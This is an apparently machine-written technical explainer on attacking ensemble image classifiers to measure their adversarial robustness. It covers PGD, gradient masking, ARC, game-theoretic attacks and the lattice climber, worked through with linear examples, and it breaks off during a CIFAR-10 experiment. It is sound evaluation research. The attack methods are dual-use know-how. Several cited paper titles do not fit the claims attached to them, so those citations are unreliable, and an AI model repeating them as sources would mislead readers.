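# Testing the adversarial robustness of ensemble classifiers: attacks on majority votes, random draws and many members

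## Ensembles, voting rules and gradient attacks

An ensemble classifier combines the outputs of several trained models, called its members, into one prediction. The members are usually neural networks or decision trees trained for the same task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and the rule that combines them may be as simple as a majority vote. Engineers have long used ensembles because the members' mistakes partly cancel, which raises accuracy on ordinary inputs. Researchers have also proposed them as a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. Researchers usually test this defense by attacking the ensemble and counting the inputs it still gets right. But they built the common attacks for single networks, and these attacks can fail on an ensemble for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

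### What an attack measures

For an input x with true class y, an altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the change δ is small and the classifier no longer predicts y. Defining "small" requires a norm to measure δ and a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget ε. Much of the work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.03. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that noise of size 0.2 makes most of these photographs unrecognisable. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

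The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. An untargeted attack succeeds if the ensemble outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. A white-box attacker knows the weights of every member and the rule that combines them. If the ensemble picks a member at random for each query, this attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Some black-box attackers instead use a transfer attack, in which they train a similar model, attack it, and expect the altered inputs to work on the target too.

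Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget:

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1{prediction at x + δ is y}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is hard to compute because it runs over every allowed change to every pixel, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Random sampling can estimate ordinary accuracy but is unreliable for finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

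An attack is therefore a search for an adversarial example within the budget. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the classifier on the altered input. If it fails, either no such example exists or the search was poor, and the failure alone does not show which. The accuracy that remains after an attack is thus an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, or an exact computation of the kind that a few types of model allow.

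Testers can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several attacks on the same model, called an attack suite, and counting an input as broken if any of them succeeds. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 images and a second breaks 35, including 15 that the first missed, robust accuracy is at most 45%, whereas neither attack alone got it below 60%. The most widely used suite, AutoAttack, contains four attacks. Even so, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the 2019 warning that researchers often measure robustness improperly.

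### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made popular. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. From a starting change δ₀, the attacker repeats

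δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(x + δₖ, y)), −ε, +ε )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the full step size η. Among all steps that change no value by more than η, this one raises the loss the most, provided the loss is close to linear over so short a distance. The clip is the projection, which returns any change that exceeds the budget to the budget's edge. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered image.

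The attacker has to choose the step size η and the number of iterations together. With ε = 8/255 and η = 2/255, a pixel value needs four steps to reach the edge of the budget from its original value and eight to cross from one edge to the other, so a three-step run can't reach part of the allowed region. Very large steps make pixel values jump back and forth between the edges. A random start places δ₀ at a random point inside the budget, which helps when the loss is flat or misleading right around the original image. With restarts, the attacker repeats the attack from new random points and keeps any successful adversarial example.

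Mądry and colleagues gave reasons to trust this simple search. On networks for CIFAR-10 and for handwritten digits, the loss levelled off after a few iterations, and the final losses from 100,000 random starts on the same image clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, they tested single networks, and restarts can matter even there. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), lengthening the attack to 100 steps lowered a model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside tester who ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of around 1.6 points, so part of the drop may be chance, but probably not all of it. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial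 Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per image raised attack success on all the datasets tested but did not change how the two kinds of model compared.

Attacking an ensemble takes more computation than attacking a single model. The natural unit for measuring it is the member pass, which is one forward and backward computation through one member. An attack of 100 steps with ten restarts on eight members takes 8,000 member passes per image.

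### Four ways to combine the members

Write M for the number of members. Member m gives each class c a raw score fₘ(x, c), called a logit. The softmax function turns a member's logits into probabilities pₘ(x, c) that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. The member's own answer Fₘ(x) is the class with the highest logit. Four aggregation rules cover nearly all the work on attacking ensembles:

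| Aggregation rule | Prediction of the ensemble |
|---|---|
| Summed logits | the class c with the largest Σₘ fₘ(x, c) |
| Averaged probabilities | the class c with the largest (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(x, c) |
| Majority vote | the class c with the largest Σₘ 1{Fₘ(x) = c} |
| Random draw | Fₘ(x) with probability αₘ, where the αₘ add up to 1 |

An ensemble of the last kind is called a randomized ensemble. Its output for a given input can vary, so its accuracy on that input is an expected value, Σₘ αₘ 1{Fₘ(x) = y}, which is the total probability of the members that classify the input correctly.

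These rules can give different results for the same input. Suppose an ensemble has three members and there are two classes. A member's margin is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. If an attacker alters an image so that the margins are +2, +2 and −5, the true class still wins the majority vote 2 to 1. A margin of z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the true class, so the three probabilities are 0.881, 0.881 and 0.007. Their average is about 0.59, so averaging probabilities also gives the true class. But the margins add up to −1, so summing the logits gives the wrong class. Drawing one member at random, with equal probabilities, gives the true class two times out of three.

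At this point the attack has changed the decision based on summed logits but not the majority vote. Pushing the third member's margin from −5 to −10 would raise the loss on the summed logits further without winning a second vote. The reverse can also happen. At margins of −0.1, −0.1 and +5, the vote is wrong but the sum is still +4.8. Summed logits are a common surrogate loss for attacking a vote, meaning a differentiable quantity that the attacker optimises in place of the real decision. Because the surrogate and the vote can disagree in either direction, a tester has to check every candidate input against the ensemble's real decision rule.

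Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, encountered the first mismatch in practice. They summed the logits of three CIFAR-10 networks, each produced by a different form of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). An attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 51.9%. On the same altered images, two of the networks still scored 65.5% and 66.8% alone. The third scored 48.8%, and its logits were pushing the sum towards the wrong class. When the three networks made a majority vote instead, the best attack left accuracy at 57.4%. Both ensemble figures are upper bounds and come from different attacks, so some of the gap between them may only reflect how hard a vote is to attack.

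### Why gradient attacks fail on ensembles

The vote is hard to attack with gradients because the vote count is piecewise constant in the input. At almost every input, a tiny change to one pixel value leaves every member's answer, and therefore the count, unchanged. The count's gradient is zero except on the boundaries where some member switches class, where it does not exist. PGD steps along the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD on the vote itself never leaves its starting point. The tester then measures accuracy under a little random noise and may report it as robustness.

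Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted its forms by cause and found that seven of the nine defences they examined depended on it. In ensembles, gradient masking has at least four causes, each of which needs a different repair.

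The missing gradient of a hard vote is one of them. The general fix is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker computes the model's output exactly on the forward pass. On the backward pass, which produces the gradient, the attacker replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a similar function that has one. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. BPDA's general definition allows any differentiable function close enough to the original step. Devvrit and colleagues reject BPDA for votes because they say it covers only steps that nearly copy their input, but that is just the special case with which the 2018 paper opens.

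For a vote, a natural candidate is the softened vote used by Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) in *MORA*, which divides each member's logits by a small temperature, 0.1 in their case, before the softmax and then averages the resulting probabilities. In the three-member example this gives about 0.67 for the true class, which matches the vote share of two in three. Lowering the temperature brings the softened vote closer to the real one but makes the gradient much weaker. For a member with a margin of +2, the slope of its probability is about 0.1 at the ordinary temperature of 1 and about 0.00000002 at a temperature of 0.1.

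Saturated softmax has the same effect without any vote. When a member gives its answer a probability very close to 1, small changes to the input hardly move that probability. In a single network, the resulting tiny gradient doesn't hinder PGD unless the computer rounds it to zero, because PGD uses only the signs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that some gradients vanished in this way for election-ballot classifiers that gave confidences of exactly 1 and 0, because floating-point numbers have limited precision. A modified loss built on differences between logits avoided the problem. Averaging the members' probabilities adds another difficulty, since a saturated member contributes almost nothing to the total gradient. The attacker therefore gets the least information about the members that most need changing.

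Gradients can also cancel when summed, even if each member's gradient is useful on its own. Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases one member's loss at a rate of 0.4 and lowers another's at a rate of 0.3. The sum is +0.1, so PGD raises the pixel by a full step, which increases the first member's loss but reduces the second's. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor performance of strong attacks on ensembles to this cancellation and to softmax averaging. The solution is to weight each member's gradient according to how much the attacker stands to gain from it.

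Gradients are also noisy in a randomized ensemble, because each query returns the gradient of whichever member was drawn, and the attacker's next step may undo the last. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces this noise by following the gradient of the expected loss, which the attacker estimates by averaging over several random draws at each step. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT for physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most viewpoints.

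With a finite list of members, the attacker does not need to sample. The expected loss is Σₘ αₘ Lₘ(x + δ, y), where Lₘ is the loss of member m, and the attacker can compute its gradient exactly. PGD on this average is called adaptive PGD, often shortened to APGD, which is also the abbreviation for Auto-PGD, a different attack inside AutoAttack. Computing the average exactly removes only the sampling noise. Member gradients can still cancel, and a lower average loss does not necessarily mean that more members classify the input correctly. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) attributes overly optimistic robustness results to the averaging itself.

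None of these causes reduces the set of adversarial examples, and they tend to produce recognizable signs, several of which Athalye and colleagues list. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attack that uses only outputs should not beat one with full access. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A larger budget should bring more successes, up to 100% when there is no limit. In the ballot experiments, one network failed the budget check because the attack's effect did not rise steadily with ε. Passing all these checks does not prove that the attack was a good one.

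### Why people expected ensembles to be robust

The argument for ensembles is that an attacker has to fool several models at once with the same change to the input. When there are many classes, the fooled members must also agree on a wrong class. If three of five members are fooled but name three different wrong classes, the true class still wins with two votes against one each. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also argues that deceiving a majority of members is substantially harder than deceiving a single model.

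Models trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes, and an ensemble of models that do is only slightly harder to attack than a single model. The same paper cites a 2020 experiment in which adversarial texts built against one classifier fooled it every time and fooled two classifiers of other designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. Results in applied fields are mixed. In network intrusion detection, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) cites one study in which ensembles did not necessarily do better than single models under attack and another in which they did.

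Several groups therefore tried to train the members so that an adversarial example for one seldom fools the others. Four of these diversity-training methods recur throughout the literature:

- GAL: Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise members whose loss gradients point in similar directions.
- ADP: Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train the members to differ in how they rate the wrong classes, so that fooled members are less likely to agree.
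- DVERGE: Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, alter images so that they mislead one member, then train the other members to label them correctly.
- TRS: *TRS* (2021) combines a penalty on similar gradients with one that keeps each member's loss smooth, because gradients at right angles do not by themselves stop attacks from transferring.

Later work has mostly added to these ideas, for example with adversarial training against publicly available models, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes.

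The claims made for the four methods differ. Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed protection only against transfer attacks, and Yang and colleagues aimed mainly at those, whereas *TRS* reports tests against eight white-box attacks. The methods also make white-box results harder to interpret. If a method works, members whose gradients point in different directions are harder to fool together, but their gradients also tend to cancel when an attacker adds them up. Plain PGD on the combined output will give a higher robust accuracy whether the members are harder to fool together or their gradients merely cancel.

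## What can be proved for ensembles of linear classifiers

An attacker can calculate how far an input is from a linear classifier's decision boundary and which direction to move the input to cross it. This makes it possible to prove whether a given attack on a randomized ensemble of linear classifiers can miss adversarial examples. The proofs cover only linear members, but they show that adaptive PGD has a fault that isn't caused by noise, saturation or too few iterations.

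A binary linear classifier computes a score fₘ(x) = wₘ·x + bₘ from a weight vector wₘ and a bias bₘ. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise, so it is right about an input with true label y if y·fₘ(x) > 0. In the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, the boundary lies at distance

ζₘ = |fₘ(x)| / ‖wₘ‖

and the shortest way to it is along the unit vector gₘ = −y·wₘ/‖wₘ‖. If the member is right about x, a change δ fools it exactly when δ·gₘ > ζₘ, that is, when δ covers more than the distance ζₘ in that direction. Multiplying wₘ and bₘ by the same positive number changes neither ζₘ nor gₘ, nor any label.

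### The auxiliary classifier

Adaptive PGD follows the gradient of the members' average cross-entropy, weighted by the draw probabilities αₘ. For a linear member the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−y·fₘ)), and its gradient is −y·λₘ·wₘ, where λₘ = 1/(1 + exp(y·fₘ(x + δ))) is the probability that the member gives to the wrong class. The gradient of the average is therefore

−y · Σₘ αₘ λₘ wₘ

A single linear classifier with weight vector w̄ = Σₘ αₘ λₘ wₘ and any bias has a cross-entropy gradient equal to −y·w̄ times a positive number, so its gradient points in the same direction as the ensemble's. PGD rescales every step to a fixed length, so only the gradient's direction matters. Attacks on the ensemble and on this classifier therefore take the same step, and if they start from the same point, they produce the same perturbation at every iteration. Dbouk and Shanbhag call the single classifier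 an auxiliary classifier. The λₘ change as δ changes, so their theorem gives a sequence of auxiliary classifiers, one per iteration.

An auxiliary classifier may not belong to the ensemble, so PGD may fool it completely while every real member still classifies the input correctly. Averaging the logits before computing the loss doesn't help, because the λₘ then drop out and the attack targets the auxiliary classifier Σₘ αₘ wₘ throughout. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) point out in *Lattice Climber Attack* that both versions push against all members at once, which works only if the members are vulnerable in similar directions.

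### Consistency, and two members that defeat the averaged attack

Adaptive PGD fails a weak requirement that Dbouk and Shanbhag set for attacks, called consistency. An attack is consistent if it finds a change that fools at least one member whenever such a change exists within the budget and every member classifies the original input correctly.

Their proof uses two members with opposite weight vectors, w and −w, and the same positive bias. The input is the origin, and the budget is twice the distance to either boundary. At the origin the two gradients cancel, so the attack never moves, although moving along w or −w would fool a member within the budget. This proves the theorem, but the counterexample only works if the attack starts with w·δ = 0. From any other start, one gradient outweighs the other, and because PGD rescales its steps, even a tiny difference moves the attack across a boundary.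 A tester who used random starts would therefore almost never see the failure.

With a slightly less symmetric pair, the attack fails from every starting point. Let the ℓ2 budget be ε = 1, with the input at the origin, true label +1 and equal draw probabilities. Member 1 has weights (0.1, 0), member 2 has weights (−0.08, 0.06), and both have bias 0.09. Each weight vector has length 0.1, so each boundary lies at distance 0.9, just inside the budget.

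| Change δ | Score of member 1 | Score of member 2 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.090 | 0.090 | 100% |
| (−0.316, −0.949) | 0.058 | 0.058 | 100% |
| (−1, 0) | −0.010 | 0.170 | 50% |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.170 | −0.010 | 50% |

The averaged attack ends at the change in the second row. Within the budget, both scores stay between −0.01 and 0.19, so λ₁ and λ₂ stay between about 0.45 and 0.50. The auxiliary classifier's weights therefore remain close to the average of the two weight vectors, which is (0.01, 0.03). The attack moves against that average to the edge of the budget at (−0.316, −0.949). The two scores are equal there, so the gradient points straight outwards and the projection returns the attack to the same place. Both members still classify the input correctly, so the tester records 100% accuracy.

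The true figure is 50%. Moving to (−1, 0) fools member 1. No allowed change fools both members, because fooling member 1 requires a first coordinate below −0.9, and also fooling member 2 would then require a second coordinate below −2.7, far outside the budget.

More iterations or restarts can't fix this, since the attack has already found the change that maximises its loss, but rescaling the scores can. Multiplying all weights and biases by ten moves no boundary and changes no label, but it makes the scores vary ten times as much. The member closer to being wrong then gets a clearly larger λ, which moves the auxiliary classifier closer to that member. For example, at a point on the edge of the budget, 10 degrees to member 1's side of (−0.316, −0.949), the gradient at the original scale points only 1.5 degrees to that side, which moves the attack back to the middle. After rescaling, it points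 17.6 degrees to that side and moves the attack further out.

The attack then settles at about (−0.958, −0.286). There, λ₁ = 0.515 and λ₂ = 0.183, and the weighted sum 0.515·(1, 0) + 0.183·(−0.8, 0.6) = (0.368, 0.110) points in exactly the opposite direction, so the attack stops moving. Member 1's score is −0.058, so it misclassifies this point. A start on the other side of the middle line leads to the mirror-image point, which member 2 misclassifies. But a start at the origin, which is on the middle line where the two scores are equal, still leads to (−0.316, −0.949), which neither member misclassifies.

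The same decision rule can thus appear 100% or 50% robust, depending on the size of its logits and whether the tester uses random starts. The version that averages logits does worse because its target never changes and rescaling doesn't help.

### ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative is ARC, short for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It works on one member at a time and checks each candidate against the expected accuracy itself, with no surrogate loss. For linear members it runs as follows:

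1. Set δ = 0, record the expected accuracy at x, and sort the members by draw probability, largest first.
2. For the next member, compute the direction gₘ and the distance ζₘ from the original input.
3. Choose a weight β for the new direction. For the first member δ is still zero, so every positive β gives the same candidate. For a later member with ζₘ < ε, set β = ε/(ε − ζₘ) · |y·wₘ·δ/‖wₘ‖ + ζₘ| + ρ, where ρ is a small positive constant (0.05ε in the authors' code).
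4. Form the candidate by adding β·gₘ to δ and rescaling the result to length ε.
5. Replace δ with the candidate if the expected accuracy there is no higher than before.
6. Go on to the next member, and stop after visiting each member once.

In the two-member example, ARC starts with member 1, whose direction is (−1, 0). The candidate is therefore (−1, 0), which lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. For member 2 the direction is (0.8, −0.6). The current δ has moved the input 0.8 further from member 2's boundary, which was already 0.9 away, so β = 10 × (0.8 + 0.9) + 0.05 = 17.05. Adding 17.05·(0.8, −0.6) to (−1, 0) gives (12.64, −10.23), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.777, −0.629), which makes member 2 wrong but member 1 right again.

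The expected accuracy is still 50%, and the rule in step 5 accepts the tie. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe the rule as requiring a strict improvement, in which case ARC would keep (−1, 0). ARC reaches the true value under either rule. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the result because gₘ, ζₘ and β stay the same.

The rule for β is what makes ARC consistent. Suppose that some allowed change fools member m. Then ζₘ < ε, because no change of length ε can cover more than ε in any direction. Suppose also that ARC has fooled nobody by the time it reaches m, and write a for y·wₘ·δ/‖wₘ‖, the distance that the current δ has moved away from m's boundary. The candidate moves towards that boundary by ε(β − a)/‖δ + β·gₘ‖. Since δ has length at most ε and gₘ has length 1, the denominator is at most ε + β. The candidate is therefore certain to fool m if

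ε(β − a)/(ε + β) > ζₘ, which rearranges to β > ε/(ε − ζₘ) · (a + ζₘ)

That is the rule in step 3, and ρ makes the inequality strict. So the expected accuracy falls when ARC reaches m, if not before, and step 5 prevents it from rising again. The argument works for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 if the formulas for distance and direction are adapted to the norm.

Consistency guarantees only that an attack fools at least one member. In an ensemble of a hundred equally likely members, a consistent attack could leave the expected accuracy at 99% when the true value is zero. A gap can appear even with two members. If we keep the weight vectors of the example but lower both biases to 0.03, each boundary lies at distance 0.3. The change (−0.316, −0.949) covers 0.316 in both members' directions and now fools both, so the true expected accuracy is zero. The averaged attack finds this change directly. ARC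 first takes (−1, 0), which fools only member 1. For member 2 it computes β = 1.62 and the candidate (0.292, −0.956), which fools member 2 but no longer fools member 1, so ARC finishes at an expected accuracy of 50%.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the angle between two linear classifiers from 0 to 180 degrees. Each attack beat the other over part of the range. A tester who has only these two attacks should run both and keep the lower accuracy for each input.

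### The best attack as a game

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) treats finding the largest possible drop in accuracy, rather than just some drop, as a zero-sum game. A learner chooses a classifier from a finite set, an attacker chooses a change within the budget, and the attacker scores 1 if the classifier is wrong. Both may randomize. The optimal attack is the distribution over changes that maximizes the lowest error rate among the classifiers.

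In the example with biases of 0.09, an attacker who always plays (−1, 0) never makes member 2 wrong, so a learner who knew this would always use member 2. An attacker who plays (−1, 0) half the time and (0.8, −0.6) the other half makes each member wrong half the time, so the learner is wrong half the time however it chooses between them. A learner who draws the two members with equal probability is wrong at most half the time against any attacker. These two strategies are the equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1/2.

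Perdomo and Singer compute such equilibria with multiplicative weights, a standard method for zero-sum games. The learner's probabilities start equal. In each round the attacker finds the best single change against the current probabilities, called a best response. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each classifier fooled by that change by 1 − r, for a fixed r between 0 and 1, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At the end the attacker draws at random from the list of changes it has collected. With r = 1/2 in the example, fooling member 1 moves the probabilities from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 2/3). The best response is then to fool member 2, which returns them to (1/2, 1/2), and the attack keeps alternating between the two changes. For n classifiers the method comes within τ of the game's value after a number of rounds proportional to ln(n)/τ².

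When a randomized ensemble's draw probabilities are fixed and known, the attacker gains nothing by randomizing, so a tester only needs to compute one best response to find the true expected accuracy under attack. The boundaries of M binary linear classifiers cut the input space into at most 2ᴹ convex regions, and within each region the same members are wrong. An exact method uses convex optimization to find the point in each region nearest to the original input, discards the regions beyond the attack budget, and picks the remaining region where the fooled members have the highest total probability. Perdomo and Singer show that this takes polynomial time if the number of classifiers is fixed. If the number can grow, deciding whether some allowed change achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for binary linear classifiers.

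Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a closely related result by reduction from a problem known to be hard, which is to decide whether some vector satisfies at least a given fraction of a list of linear inequalities. In the reduction, each inequality is the condition for fooling one member, every member is equally likely to be drawn, and the attack budget is large enough to reach every region. The ensemble's error at a point is then the fraction of inequalities that the point satisfies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time attack can always find the true expected accuracy, even when the members are linear and the attacker knows their weights.

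Perdomo and Singer therefore offer a faster approximation, which replaces each member's error with the reverse hinge loss, max(y·fₘ, 0). This loss is zero exactly when the member is wrong. For linear members the weighted sum of these losses is convex in δ, so PGD comes within τ of the minimum after a number of steps proportional to ε²/τ². If some allowed change makes every member wrong, the minimum is zero and the approximation finds a near-optimal attack.

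If no such change exists, the guarantee does not apply. In the example with biases of 0.09, the average reverse hinge loss is 0.085 at (−1, 0) and reaches its minimum of 0.058 at (−0.316, −0.949). Minimizing this approximation therefore selects the second change, which fools neither member. Both members have the same loss there, so multiplicative weights keeps their probabilities equal and returns the same change in every round.

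An experiment on real images shows that attacking the classifier with averaged weights can be a poor approximation to the best attack on an ensemble. Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers to distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2, blanking a random three quarters of the pixels for each classifier so that their boundaries would differ. They then attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly, using perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.3. The optimal attack on the classifier with averaged weights reduced the five classifiers' mean accuracy to 31.4%, while the exact best response reduced it to 12%. This mean is also the expected accuracy when one of the five is drawn with equal probability.

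They also measured how often the attack failed against the classifier that was hardest to fool on each image. Multiplicative weights lowered this rate to 16.8% with exact best responses, but only to 52% with a multiclass version of the approximation. These gaps are probably larger than they would be for most ensembles, because the blanked pixels made the classifiers unusually different and the budget was in the range where attacks fool some members but not all.

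### The lattice climber

The approximation works when one change can fool every member of the group under attack. The lattice climber attack uses it only on such groups, which it builds by adding one member at a time.

*Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023), an earlier version of the work, defines a member's vulnerability region as the set of allowed inputs that the member gets wrong. A group's region is the overlap of its members' regions, and if it is not empty, a single change to the input fools the whole group. When two members both classify the original input correctly, there are four possible cases: neither has a vulnerability region, only one does, both do but the regions don't overlap, or the regions overlap. The example is in the third case with biases of 0.09 and in the fourth with biases of 0.03.

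If one change fools a group, it also fools every smaller group inside it. The foolable groups, ordered by inclusion, therefore form a structure that mathematicians call a semilattice, with the empty group at the bottom. An attacker wants to climb as high as possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define three properties of an attack, in increasing order of strength:

- It is effective if it raises the ensemble's error whenever some allowed change does.
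- It is maximal if the group it fools can't take in another member, meaning that no allowed change fools the group together with any member outside it.
- It is optimal if it achieves the highest possible error.

They treat effectiveness as another name for consistency, but their definition omits the condition that every member classifies the original input correctly. Without that condition, ARC doesn't always meet the definition. If the example's biases are −0.001 and 0.03, member 1 is already wrong at the origin. The change (0, −1) fools both members, yet ARC never gets below the 50% it started with. The claims about effectiveness hold only if the condition is restored.

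With the condition restored, the averaged attack is neither effective nor maximal, as the example with biases of 0.09 shows. ARC is effective for binary linear members but not maximal, because with biases of 0.03 it fools one member when it could have fooled both. The hardness result implies that no fast attack can be optimal, so the authors aim for maximality.

The lattice climber keeps a pool of members that the current change to the input fools. It goes through the ensemble in a fixed order, usually by decreasing draw probability. For each new member, it runs PGD from the current change on the average reverse hinge loss of the pool plus that member. If the loss reaches zero, the member joins the pool and the new change replaces the old one. Otherwise, the climber permanently discards the member.

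With biases of 0.03, the climber first adds member 1 to the pool. PGD then finds a change that fools both members, so the climber adds member 2 as well and the expected accuracy is zero. With biases of 0.09, the second search fails, so the climber leaves member 2 out and the expected accuracy is 50%. Both results are correct. The climber is always optimal for two members taken in decreasing order of probability, provided that the inner search finds a suitable change whenever one exists.

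The final pool can be proved maximal by contradiction. If it were not, some rejected member could have joined it. The pool was no larger when the climber tried that member, so a single change could have fooled that earlier pool and the member together. The search would have found such a change and the member would have joined, which contradicts its rejection. This proof relies on the 2023 definition of a group's region. The 2025 version defines the region as the inputs that fool the group's members and no others, so a smaller group's region can be empty when a larger group's is not.

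The proof also assumes that PGD brings the loss exactly to zero, but the published argument for this is mistaken. It takes the smallest positive value of the average reverse hinge loss to be 1/M. That would be true of an average count of errors, but the reverse hinge loss is continuous and can be arbitrarily small while a member is still right. A different argument proves the conclusion, provided that some allowed input lies strictly on the wrong side of every boundary in question. If PGD uses the raw gradient and a small enough step, each update reduces the squared distance to that input by at least a fixed amount, so the search ends after finitely many steps. How small the step must be depends on how far past the boundaries that input lies, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

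A maximal group is not always the best one. Suppose that an ensemble has four equally likely members and that the maximal foolable groups are {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4} and {3, 4}. If the climber takes the members in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it fools three of them and leaves an expected accuracy of 25%. If it starts with member 4 and then tries 1, 2 and 3, it ends with {1, 4} and leaves 50%. Running the climber in several orders and keeping the lowest accuracy can strengthen the attack but never weaken it. With T steps per search, the climber needs up to T·M(M + 1)/2 member passes, compared with T·M for the averaged attack.

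Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the three attacks on randomly generated linear classifiers in 128 dimensions, with 1,000 trials for each ensemble size. The lattice climber did the most damage on average at every size and in every configuration. When all the boundaries were close to the input, the averaged attack also did very well with up to six members, while ARC got much worse as members were added. When the boundaries were near the edge of the budget, overlaps were rarer and the three attacks performed more similarly.

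### Where the proofs stop for neural networks

The auxiliary-classifier theorem partly carries over to neural networks. The gradient of an average loss is always the average of the members' gradients, so adaptive PGD still follows an averaged direction that may not be a good attack on any single member. But a network's gradient changes with the input, so the averaged gradient no longer corresponds to a single linear classifier. The inconsistency result holds for networks in a narrow sense, because a linear classifier is a very simple network and one counterexample is enough to prove inconsistency. It doesn't show how often adaptive PGD fails on trained networks.

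ARC's proof applies less widely, because the rule for β needs the exact distance and direction to each boundary. For a network, Dbouk and Shanbhag approximate each member by a linear function around the current input, use it to estimate the distance and direction, and repeat the process in limited steps. A candidate that is certain to fool the linear approximation may therefore not fool the network.

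The lattice climber relies on convexity, but the reverse hinge loss of a network can have many local minima. An unsuccessful search therefore no longer shows that a group of members can't be fooled together, and the climber might reject a member that belonged in the pool. So the version for networks keeps any change that raises the ensemble's error and rebuilds the pool from whichever members that change fools. For networks, neither this version's maximality nor ARC's consistency is guaranteed, but both attacks have often found far lower accuracies on trained networks than the averaged attack has.

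The convergence proof for multiplicative weights holds for any finite set of classifiers, linear or not, as long as the attacker can compute best responses. Nobody has an efficient exact way to compute them for networks. Perdomo and Singer instead use PGD on a reverse hinge loss built from the logits, and state that they can prove nothing about this substitute. The hardness results extend to networks, because an efficient attack that always found the true expected accuracy of a randomized ensemble of networks would also find it for linear members.

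## Experiments on ensembles that pick one member at random

Since nobody can efficiently compute the true robust accuracy of a randomized ensemble of neural networks, researchers run several attacks on the same ensemble and rely on the lowest accuracy. In a 2022 comparison, switching to a better attack turned an apparent gain of 15 percentage points over a single network into a loss.

### Boosted adversarial training

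Pinot and colleagues proposed boosted adversarial training, or BAT, in 2020. It produces two members with the same architecture. Member 1 comes from ordinary adversarial training. The defender then alters the training images to fool member 1 and trains member 2 to label them correctly. The defender never attacks member 2 during training. The finished ensemble answers each query with one of the two, so a query takes no more computation than with a single network.

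Dbouk and Shanbhag reproduced the claimed gain of about 15 points under adaptive PGD. They used ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Member 1 alone scored 45.66% under PGD, while the ensemble scored 61.10% under adaptive PGD. They had searched for the draw probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD, and the best probabilities they found had member 1 drawn about 90% of the time.

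The members' own scores show that 61.10% can't be right. Member 2 labels 77.64% of unaltered test images correctly but none under PGD. An attacker can therefore attack the members separately and keep whichever change does more damage. PGD makes member 1 wrong on 54.34% of the images, which leaves an expected accuracy of at most 10% on those. On the other 45.66%, the attacker fools member 2 instead, which leaves at most 90%. The overall expected accuracy is then at most

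0.5434 × 0.1 + 0.4566 × 0.9 = 46.5%

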